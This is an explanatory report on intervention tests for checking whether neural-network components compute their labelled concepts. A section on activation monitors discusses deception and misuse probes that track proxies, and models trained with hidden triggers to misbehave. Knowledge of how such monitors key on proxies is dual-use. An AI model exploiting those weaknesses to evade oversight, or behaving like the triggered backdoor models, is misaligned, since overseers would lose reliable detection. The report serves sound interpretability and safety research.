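# Intervention tests for whether a part of a neural network computes its intended concept

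## Components, concepts and proxies

An intervention test is an experiment in which a researcher deliberately changes one thing in a neural network's input or internal state and checks whether the result agrees with a claim about what some part of the network does. Such tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained network as well as its outputs. The claim usually labels the part with a concept, for example by saying that a neuron detects dogs or that a direction tracks false statements. Researchers choose the label because the part is active when dogs or false statements are present. But dogs and false statements usually appear alongside other things, and the part may be responding to one of those instead.

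### Inside a network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations change with each input.

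Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the ones before it. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers study directions as well as single neurons because one neuron can respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

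Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this stream twice. First come the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text: a head works out how much weight to give each position it can draw on, then adds a mix of information from those positions in that proportion. After them comes a block of ordinary neurons, the MLP, which works on each position separately. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

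h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn(h) is the sum of what all the heads in the layer contribute. Since the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take out what one head has added and put something else in its place.

In this report, a component is any part of a network whose activation researchers can read and replace, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction, a named slot, a layer or a larger module. To replace an activation, the researcher runs the network on an input up to the component, substitutes another value for the one the component produced, and continues the run, so that everything downstream computes with the new value. The weights do not change, and the replacement does not carry over to the next run.

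To measure the effect, one picks a number that summarises the output, such as the score the network gives to the answer "dog", and compares it across the two runs. Barez and colleagues write this as

s(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← h̃))

Here f is the network, x the input, S the component, h̃ the substitute activation and M the summary number. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.92 in the ordinary run and 0.35 after the replacement, the effect is 0.57. How to interpret this effect depends heavily on where h̃ came from.

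### A unit labelled "dog"

Suppose someone labels a neuron in an image classifier "dog" because it is active on nearly every photograph of a dog. The dogs in these photographs usually stand on grass.

The concept in this example is "contains a dog", a property of the input that is defined independently of the network. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include concepts that humans have no name for. The narrower sense is more useful for a test, because someone must be able to tell whether the picture contains a dog without looking at the neuron's activation. "Contains grass" is a proxy, a distinct property that usually occurs with the concept. If the neuron's activation tracks the dog whether or not there is grass, the neuron is a detector. If it tracks the grass, it is a proxy detector, and its label is wrong even if it has worked well so far. A neuron can also respond somewhat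 to both.

Counting how often a neuron is right doesn't show whether it detects dogs or something that usually appears with them. Suppose half the photographs contain a dog, and grass appears in 95% of the dog photographs but only 5% of the others. A neuron that responds only to grass will be right about dogs 95% of the time. A real dog detector that misses small and half-hidden dogs might be right 90% of the time. Accuracy would rank the grass neuron higher, and collecting more photographs of the same kind would only increase confidence in this mistaken ranking.

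Pictures of dogs on sand and of empty lawns can distinguish a neuron that detects dogs from one that detects grass as a proxy, because the two respond differently to them. But such pictures are rare in natural data, so they have little effect on an overall score. They also introduce other correlations, since dogs on sand tend to appear with sea and sky. If dogs and grass always appeared together, no number of photographs could distinguish the two neurons.

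Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that a probe trained without any examples of a concept can still score well above chance on it. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from a network's activations whether some property is present. A linear probe does this by choosing a direction in the space of activations. For a concept such as "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on activations from ResNet50, a widely used image network. They then trained a second probe, replacing the horse pictures with pictures that contained no horse but that the first probe had wrongly classified as horses. Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on misclassified pictures averaged 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

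The directions were also close. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between each ordinary probe and its deliberately misaligned counterpart averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which are different concepts found in the same room. A good part of what the ordinary probes had learned was therefore probably things that appear alongside the concept, rather than the concept itself. The experiment trained each probe on only 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it, in a space so large that a probe could separate any such training set perfectly. Probes with more data may do better, but the result shows that a respectable score does not guarantee a correct label.

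Labels for single neurons have the same problem. Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the images that activate it most and describing what they have in common, but those images may share more than one feature. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller image network, whose top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Tests of the two labels gave activation rates of 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards, so the beards were probably incidental. Even a rate of 0.98 doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to some other feature of curly-coated animals.

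Proxies also occur in text. A probe that sorts words by part of speech may be relying on how common each word is, since frequency and part of speech are correlated, as Barez and colleagues note.

### Observation and intervention

All the evidence so far is observational, apart from the made-up replacement in the dog network. The researcher takes inputs as they come, or picks them from a collection, and records what the component does. In an intervention, the researcher sets something to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond. The difference matters because photographs of dogs are more likely to contain grass, so either the dog or the grass could cause a high activation on dog pictures. If the researcher paints out the dog but leaves the grass, and the activation barely changes, then the dog was not keeping it high.

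*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal version. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Writing a substitute activation into a running network is a hard intervention, because the neuron's usual computation no longer determines its value, while everything after it is computed by the same rules as before.

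Painting a dog out of a photograph is a less clear case of an intervention. The researcher does choose the network's input, but whether the photograph contains a dog depends on thousands of pixels, and the edit may change more of them than intended.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a method for recovering the features of a toy network whose true internal features were known in advance. At its best setting, the method found directions that matched the right features with a precision of 1.00. The paper argues that even this result is correlational, and that another measurement of the same representation would not change that. Showing that a direction has the causal role its label implies requires altering the direction and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

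Neural networks are unusually well suited to intervention tests because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in them with perfect precision. Nobody can do this with the weather, an economy or a brain. In a sense, the causal facts about a network are already known, because one can follow its arithmetic step by step, as the Stanford AI Lab observes in an introduction to these methods. But following the arithmetic doesn't explain what the network does in terms of concepts such as "dog".

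A brain region can respond strongly to a concept without being specific to it. Neuroscientists often locate a concept by finding the regions that respond most to pictures of it. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tested regions that an earlier method had identified this way for 260 visual concepts. It compared the response to each concept with the response to related pictures and to copies edited to remove the concept. Roughly 70% of the regions failed this test. The supposed surfing region, for example, probably responds to water, people or body posture.

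The figure needs careful interpretation. A model of the brain predicted the responses to the generated and edited pictures, and the comparison was hard because it set each concept against the alternatives that excited the region most. Related pictures also seem to have caused more of the failures than the edits did. Still, these regions had passed the usual standard.

### Where each kind of test acts

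Interventions on a network differ chiefly in the place where the researcher reaches in.

In an input edit, the researcher changes one property of the input, for example by removing the dog or replacing the lawn with a beach, and records the component's activation. This shows which property the activation follows, but not whether the rest of the network uses that activation.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average over many inputs. This tests whether the network's output depends on what the component normally supplies.

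Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, runs the network on one input, the base, while replacing a component's activation with the one it had on a second input, the source. If the base shows an empty street and the source shows a dog on a lawn, patching tests whether the activation alone can carry "dog" from one run to the other. But the activation may carry "grass" instead, so the choice of base and source matters a lot.

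Concept interventions require a network designed for them, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. Overwriting the number predicted for "dog", for example, shows whether the final answer changes as it should if that number represents "dog".

The Stanford AI Lab treats input changes, zeroed activations and swaps between runs as one kind of intervention, differing in which variable they fix and what value they fix it to. Their results can therefore be combined, but the tests are not interchangeable. For example, a component can pass an ablation test by a wide margin because the network relies on it to detect grass rather than the intended concept.

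### Monitors inherit the mistake

In practice, the label on a component matters most when a monitor relies on it. An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes in a model's internal activations while the model generates text. It needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations, and it can score every token as it appears. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites these advantages, along with practical problems that still keep such monitors from wide adoption. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has nevertheless deployed such monitors, called probes, against misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

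Their test case was requests for help with cyberattacks, chosen partly because harmful requests look so much like legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems. If a probe labeled "cyberattack" actually tracks the vocabulary of computer security, it will block defenders, who use that vocabulary all day, and let through an attacker who words the request plainly. Both errors come from the wrong label, and neither will show up on test data where security vocabulary happens to distinguish attackers from other users.

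Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. This could happen even if the probes detected the intended concept rather than a proxy, because averaging over a very long text would weaken the signal from a few harmful lines.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. They ran the probes on text that was false or sounded deceptive but deceived nobody. The examples included sarcasm, the model's replies in a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor's line that the model recited in a rehearsal. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these examples as deceptive. The probes did much better on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, with false alarm rates below 36%.

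When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with a peasant's beliefs, one probe raised a false alarm 96% of the time and the other 4%. The two probes had the same label but had evidently learned to follow different things, neither of which was intent to deceive. Gupta and colleagues caution that this result may not carry over to other probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) similarly describes an earlier deception probe that sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

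One might argue that an alarm only has to go off at the right time, whatever it actually detects. Barez and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that a safety filter can rely on detection without an account of the mechanism. Their example is a set of models that researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. A simple probe was built from pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. It scored a randomly chosen triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

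That detector works very well on those models. But MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built it, attributed its success to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions could separate them. A direction that tracked the trigger and had nothing to do with danger could have scored as well, but it would miss a model that misbehaved without a trigger.

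## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

A label such as "dog" cannot fail a test until someone has said which results it rules out. Suppose a neuron labeled "dog" is active on a picture of a wolf. The label may be wrong, or whoever wrote it may have meant "dog" loosely. If the neuron is inactive on a picture of a dog in a dark kennel, a defender can answer that the label applied only to clear photographs. Either interpretation of the label may be fair, but only if the defender chose it before seeing the result.

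Before testing, the researcher has to specify how to read the component, which inputs the concept covers, and over what range of inputs the claim holds. The researcher also has to specify whether the claim is only about what information the activation carries or also about how the network uses it, which other properties the component might represent instead, and which result would refute the claim.

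### Reading the component

A neuron in an image network often produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture, and a neuron in a language model produces one for each token. Researchers must decide whether to use the largest activation or the average, and how large that value must be for the neuron to count as active.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, contains a small example in which the read-out decides the answer. Put in terms of animals, let a component's activation be h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ is 1 if the picture contains a dog and 0 if not, and f₂ does the same for cats. Each animal appears independently with probability p. The best linear read-out of "dog" from h explains exactly half of the variance in f₁, however rare the animals are. A read-out that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero goes wrong only when both animals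 appear, and it explains a share

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is about 99% when each animal appears in 1% of pictures. One researcher would report that the component tracks dogs poorly and another that it tracks them almost perfectly, and each would be right about their own read-out.

### What the label covers

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues evaluated labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. To make the labels testable, they treated each label's meaning as a set of strings. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains "2001" and also "the year before 2002". Even for a label this clear, they had to decide whether "between" includes 2000 and 2003, and they chose to include both.

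Many labels were too vague to test clearly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover cheese or all of Italian cooking. Another label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If that neuron responds to a question mark, it is unclear whether the label is wrong.

### The range of inputs

The inputs that most activate a component, and therefore the label they suggest, depend on the dataset researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, across several datasets. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described events such as an RAF pilot ramming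 a German bomber. In novels, they showed characters producing documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

Two annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections of sentences, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the shape of BERT's activation space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore have something in common. A coherent list of top examples is thus weak evidence that a component is special, and even weaker evidence that its label is right.

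An easy check is to write new inputs that fit the label and see whether the component responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, described one as instructions for web development and another as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit these descriptions activated neither feature. The supposed verb feature responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to showcase the paper's own labelling method, so they don't show how common such failures are.

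Automatic scores for labels have a similar weakness. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in these scores to choices in the labelling pipeline. The choice of text corpus even determined which features could be scored.

### Encoded and used

A component encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from its activation, and the network uses the concept there if its later computation depends on it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, applied this distinction to single neurons. They used three methods to rank the neurons of multilingual BERT by relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense, then changed the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. A simple ranking by differences in average activation found the neurons that most affected the predictions,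 although it was not the best at finding neurons for a probe to read. The encoded information overlapped only partly with the information the model used.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a model can use a property only if the property can be extracted from its representations, but an extractable property may go unused. A poor score from one kind of probe does not prove that a property cannot be extracted, as the dog-and-cat component shows.

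*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) puts numbers on the gap. Let V be the correct value, H the model's internal state just before it answers, and Y the answer. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

and the ratio of used to available information lies between 0 and 1. A ratio near 0 means that the state encodes the answer but the output ignores it. This works because H is the model's whole state at that point, so whatever the output reflects about V must have passed through it. For a single neuron the same ratio would mislead, since the output could get V by another route while the neuron contributed nothing.

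Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found a large gap of this kind. They had language models sort 60 items from a personality questionnaire into five traits, and identified neurons that responded selectively to each trait. For some traits, forcing these neurons to extreme values moved a probe's reading to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own labels moved less, by up to roughly 50%, and often toward untargeted traits. They intervened on the top 30% of neurons, so the weaker effect on generation did not come from changing too few. The strong effect on the probe is less impressive than it sounds, because the intervention changed the neurons that best separated the traits.

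### Rivals and the result that would refute the claim

The claim must include rival concepts, such as "grass" for the dog neuron, and inputs on which they predict a different result from the intended concept. It must also include a result that would count against it. Published work seldom does this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, reviewed ten interpretability papers and found that none had a test that could have falsified its central causal claim, though three had a partial check. None had a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would support such a claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and only one person coded them, so these counts don't estimate how common the omissions are across the field.

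*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out a stricter routine. The researcher fixes the intervention site, the controls and the decision rule in advance, then analyses the held-out test data once. If the method fails on that data, the researcher may not try another, because trying methods until one succeeds is a search, and the eventual success is not evidence.

Eftekharizadeh also argues that a failed intervention supports only the verdict "not established", since the network might use the concept in another place or form. A claim can still be refutable if it is worded precisely. A failed test can refute "replacing this neuron's activation lowers the score for 'dog' by at least 0.1 on these pictures", but no number of failed tests can refute "the network uses the concept somewhere".

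For the dog neuron, a testable claim about encoding could be that, on outdoor daylight photographs, its largest activation exceeds 2 when at least half of a domestic dog is visible, whatever the dog is standing on, and stays below 2 otherwise. The claim fails if the activation exceeds 2 on fewer than 80% of photographs of dogs on sand or on more than 10% of photographs of empty lawns. These figures are arbitrary, but anyone can check whether the neuron meets them, and a neuron that detects grass would fail both tests.

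### A ladder of claims

Claims about a component come in different strengths, and evidence for a weak one often gets reported as support for a stronger one.

| Claim | What it means for the dog neuron | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The neuron is active more often on dog pictures than on others in a given collection | Equal rates on fresh pictures from that collection |
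| Decodability | A stated read-out recovers "dog" from the activation with a stated accuracy on new pictures | Lower accuracy |
| Intervention effect | Replacing the activation changes the network's answer by a stated amount | A smaller change, or none |
| Specific causal contribution | The answer changes as "dog" predicts, and more than it does after a comparable replacement with no information about dogs | The comparable replacement has as much effect |
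| Mechanistic role | The neuron performs a stated operation, such as combining evidence of fur and snout and passing the result to the units that choose a breed | Effects in the wrong place, or on the wrong quantities |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's coarser ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened on the same input under a change that nobody made). Its example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If a probe on a layer predicts refusals, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If forcing the layer's activations to a certain value produces more refusals, we can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that we have found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will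 hold against new prompts designed to get around it. Automatically written labels belong on the lowest rung, association, because they only predict when a feature will be active.

The table divides the middle of Pearl's ladder more finely because almost any disturbance can change a network's output. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that the language model Qwen2.5-7B needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing five of these heads damaged the model's answers to such problems far more than its answers to other kinds of problem. The heads contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's own activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results alone do not show that the leading head carries the instruction to add.

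Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 when the copied activation came from a problem with the same operation as the target, so the head had carried over something broader than "add". In a separate test, the operation was easy to decode from one direction, but changing that direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way. This rules out a large effect for that direction at that layer, but another part of the model may still carry the operation.

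A comparable replacement has to be close to the real one in every respect except the concept. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option, which made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The question was whether a model draws on this cue again when it later explains its answer. In the strongest case, the researcher fitted a direction that recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. By that standard the claim would have passed. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. What counts as evidence for the claim is the difference,

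specificity = Δ(real direction) − Δ(control direction)

where Δ is the size of the effect.

Even a specific effect does not show what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, yet permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream. Hu and colleagues recommend naming the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a similar standard for its highest level of claim, where an account must predict the results of interventions that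 were not used to build it.

### Testing GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues audited labels from a 2023 OpenAI project covering about 300,000 neurons. The project scored each label by comparing the neuron's real activations with those that GPT-4 predicted from the label. Only about 1,700 labels scored 0.8 or more, and the audit drew 300 neurons from that group.

Its formal claim about encoding is that, for every input q in a test set,

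a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

where a(q) is the neuron's activation and ⟦E⟧ is the set of strings that the label E covers. To catch missing activations, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases covered by each label and put them into sentences. To catch unwanted ones, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

The labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0. As an example of the errors, the neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to a "Thursday" but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

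The audit treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so its precision is the share of inputs covered by the label on which the neuron was active. People who treat the neuron as a detector of the concept normally call that share recall. In their terms, the neurons detected 64% of the inputs they should have, and half of their detections were false positives.

How could labels with such high scores do so badly? Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. The top five would all contain "2000", as the label predicts. The mistake would show only if a random excerpt contained "2001". If a share r of excerpts do, the chance of that is

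1 − (1 − r)⁵ ≈ 5r

or about 0.5% when one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001. The false label would get a perfect score almost every time, although half of what it covers leaves the neuron inactive.

The audit counted any activation above zero, but OpenAI had said only that high-scoring labels explain most of a neuron's behaviour when it is strongly active. Some of the errors the audit counted may therefore be weak activations that the labels were never meant to describe. That would not explain the neurons that stayed inactive on more than a third of the inputs their labels covered.

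The second formal claim is about use. For every base b and source s in a set of prompts,

τ(M with a ← z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

where M is the model, z is the neuron's activation on s, and τ picks out the relevant behaviour. Given "The year after 2023 is", but with the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron had this effect. They also swapped groups of neurons, using tasks about numbers, verb tense, time expressions and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as random ones, except that neurons with labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better than either, which shows that groups of neurons with causal effects existed but the labels were a poor way to find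 them.

The test of single neurons is weaker evidence against the labels. If hundreds of neurons together represent a year, changing one may have no visible effect even if its label is right. A neuron that perfectly detected whether a word was a year would also fail the test, because its activation would be the same for 2000 and 2023, so swapping it could not turn one answer into the other. To pass, its activation would have to differ between years, and a label such as "years" does not specify whether it should.

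### What a statistical guarantee covers

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training looks for a model that matches human labels, while neuron labelling looks for a human concept c, from a list C, that matches a neuron f. The match is a similarity score such as accuracy, estimated on a sample of n inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's estimated accuracy lies within

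r = √( log(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, provided that the list is finite and the inputs are independent draws from the same source. The chosen label is then at most 2r worse than the best on the list. With 1,000 candidate concepts, 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, r is about 0.023, so the chosen label's accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the best available.

A tight bound is of little use, however, if the measure is poor. In one simulation, the concept appears in 0.1% of inputs and the neuron is active on 5%. Accuracy is 95% and converges faster than the other measures tested, yet only 1.8% of the inputs that activate the neuron contain the concept. AUROC, the chance that the neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on one without it, avoids this flaw. But for a concept this rare, the corresponding margin with 10,000 pictures is about 0.73, which makes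 the guarantee useless.

Yan and colleagues also repeat the labelling on 100 resampled versions of the data and collect the labels that come up most often. They bound the probability that this set contains the right label by assuming, among other things, that the right concept is on the candidate list and beats every other concept by a fixed margin. They also treat the 100 runs as independent trials in the proof, although all the runs resample the same pictures.

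All these guarantees concern the similarity between a label and an activation. Their formulas don't include the rest of the network, so they cannot show that anything downstream uses the concept. They also cannot rule out that the activation responds to a proxy for the concept. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly represents lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the opacity almost always occur together in the sample, "lung opacity" will get a high similarity score, and adding more X-rays from the same source will not correct it.

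## Editing the input

Since photographs of dogs without grass, or of grass without dogs, are rare, most tests create them. An original input x and an edited version x′ that differs from it in one property form a minimal pair, and the effect of the edit on a component with activation a is

effect = a(x′) − a(x)

averaged over many pairs, since any single picture may have quirks of its own.

### A crossed design

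Two properties can occur in four combinations, and a crossed design fills each with the same number of pictures. Take an invented neuron with these mean activations:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| No dog | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Adding a dog raises the activation by 0.20 on grass and by 0.25 elsewhere, an average of 0.225. Adding grass raises it by 0.55 when there is a dog and by 0.60 when there is none, an average of 0.575. The neuron responds to dogs, but it responds about two and a half times as strongly to grass.

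Natural photographs would hide this. If 90% of dog pictures and 10% of the others show grass, the means are

with a dog: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.845

without a dog: 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.16

and the neuron looks like a good dog detector. Because the two grass rates happen to add up to 1, the gap splits exactly into a dog part and a grass part:

0.845 − 0.16 = 0.225 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.575 = 0.225 + 0.46

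Two-thirds of the apparent response to dogs is a response to grass. If half the pictures contain a dog, sorting all the pictures by grass would give a wider gap (0.755) than sorting them by dog, but someone who already believes the label "dog" has little reason to try this.

The most informative cells are "dog, no grass" and "grass, no dog", because the two labels predict opposite orders for them. Here the mean is higher for grass alone (0.70) than for a dog alone (0.35), which favors the grass label. Conflict pairs for activation patching work on the same principle. All four means are still worth reporting. A neuron that responds only to dogs on grass, with 0.90 in that cell and 0.10 in the other three, would have an average effect of 0.40 for each property, and the averages alone would suggest that either property excites it on its own.

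Sometimes a large natural collection can fill the table without editing. Among 10,000 photographs with the proportions above, half of them of dogs, about 500 show a dog off grass and 500 show grass without a dog. Keeping 500 from each cell gives a balanced set of 2,000 photographs with no editing artefacts. However, dogs off grass still tend to appear with particular other things. Each further property also doubles the number of cells, so five properties need 32, and some will be empty in any collection.

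### Deleting the labelled object

Image editors can now remove an object from a photograph and fill in the background. This works for concepts that are separate, visible things, and it leaves in place whatever usually appears with them, as the test requires.

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) deleted concepts from images to check labels that their method had given to neurons near the end of a ResNet50 trained to recognise places. They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and prompted an image-editing model to remove the labelled concept. Removing a volcano brought the activation of the "volcano" neuron close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for the "steam train" neuron. Removing or altering a barometer lowered a third neuron's activation by less.

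A fall to near zero shows that the remaining scenery was not enough to keep the neuron active. Deleting the dog from the lawn pictures above would lower the invented neuron's activation only from 0.90 to 0.70. But deleting the volcano removed both its cone and its smoke, so the neuron may detect a smoke plume. Deleting only the smoke would test that.

Testing a neuron on the photographs that activate it most also biases the result towards confirming its label, because almost any change to such a photograph is likely to lower the activation. A drop is therefore weak evidence for the label unless it is compared with the drop caused by an irrelevant edit.

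Golbari and colleagues, who showed that strong responses in brain regions often lack specificity, used a stricter scoring rule that would work equally well for a neuron. For each picture of a concept, a language model proposed ten small edits that would each remove the concept. The score was the region's response to the original picture minus its strongest response to any edited version.

For one subject, choosing regions by this score and a similar one for related pictures cut the share of concepts with a false localisation from 73.4% to 23%. These figures overstate the improvement, because the new method named no region for many concepts. It named a region that passed for 38.7% of all concepts, so about 37% of the regions it named failed.

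### Generating examples from the label

A researcher can also have an image generator draw the concept that the label names. This helps when the concept is rare in the available photographs, provided the generator can draw it well.

Ji and colleagues counted how often such pictures strongly activate the neuron. Their activation rate is

AR = share of generated pictures with a(x) > T

where T is the level that only 1% of natural pictures exceed. On ResNet-50, their labels had an average rate of 86.29%, against 57.91% for labels from an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Part of that lead comes from the scoring, since they discarded every label below the initial average and then took the mean of the rest. Without this verification step their method averaged 72.87%.

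A high rate shows that pictures made from the label excite the neuron, but something other than the labelled concept may be exciting it. Image generators learn from photographs, so they are likely to put a dog on grass unless the prompt specifies another setting. If 90% of the generated dogs stood on grass, and T were 0.5, the invented neuron above would score about 90% for "dog". Zaigrajew and colleagues varied the camera angle and lighting in their prompts but left the surroundings to the generator. Asking explicitly for "a dog on sand" and "an empty lawn" is better, because the generator then produces images for the crossed design.

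Their results show why generated pictures alone aren't enough to test a label. A picture generated from a neuron's label activated the neuron more than a random natural picture did 95% of the time. But across whole collections of natural pictures, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well each picture matched the label averaged only about 0.05. The correlation may be low partly because of the separate model that judged the match, and a rare concept can't produce a high correlation across thousands of unrelated pictures. Even so, a label can describe something that activates a neuron without describing most of what the neuron does.

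The results also depend on the generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues proposed labels with a generator other than the benchmark's, the 95% fell to 93%, while the correlation on natural pictures barely changed. The problem is larger for unusual images. Ji and colleagues' average rate was 84.40% for a network trained on ordinary scenes but 75.45% for one trained on satellite images, which look very different from the ones the generator produces.

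### Neurons that respond to an absence

Deletion has a blind spot. Some neurons are active partly because something is missing, and nobody can delete what is not there.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this by an edit. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a given input, if adding the concept lowers its activation:

a(x with the concept) < a(x without it)

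Suppose a neuron computes u − v, where u is high when a picture shows an Irish setter's coat and v is high when it shows a spaniel's snout. The neuron will be most active on pictures with the coat and without the snout. Its top images all show setters, so "Irish setter" seems a complete label, but inspecting those images won't reveal that a spaniel's snout lowers the neuron's activity.

Hesse and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks using the 100 pictures that most activated each neuron or channel in a network's last main layer. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each picture, taken either from the images that activated the neuron or channel least or from random images. In VGG19, an older image network, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. Both kinds of patch created the same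 sort of hard edges, so the edges account for about 0.30 of the total drop of 2.04, and the content of the least-activating patch accounts for the other 1.74.

ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with figures of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, where the figures were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. Patches that normally excite a neuron also lowered ViT-B/16's average slightly, to −0.17, so pasting anything into a corner seems to lower it.

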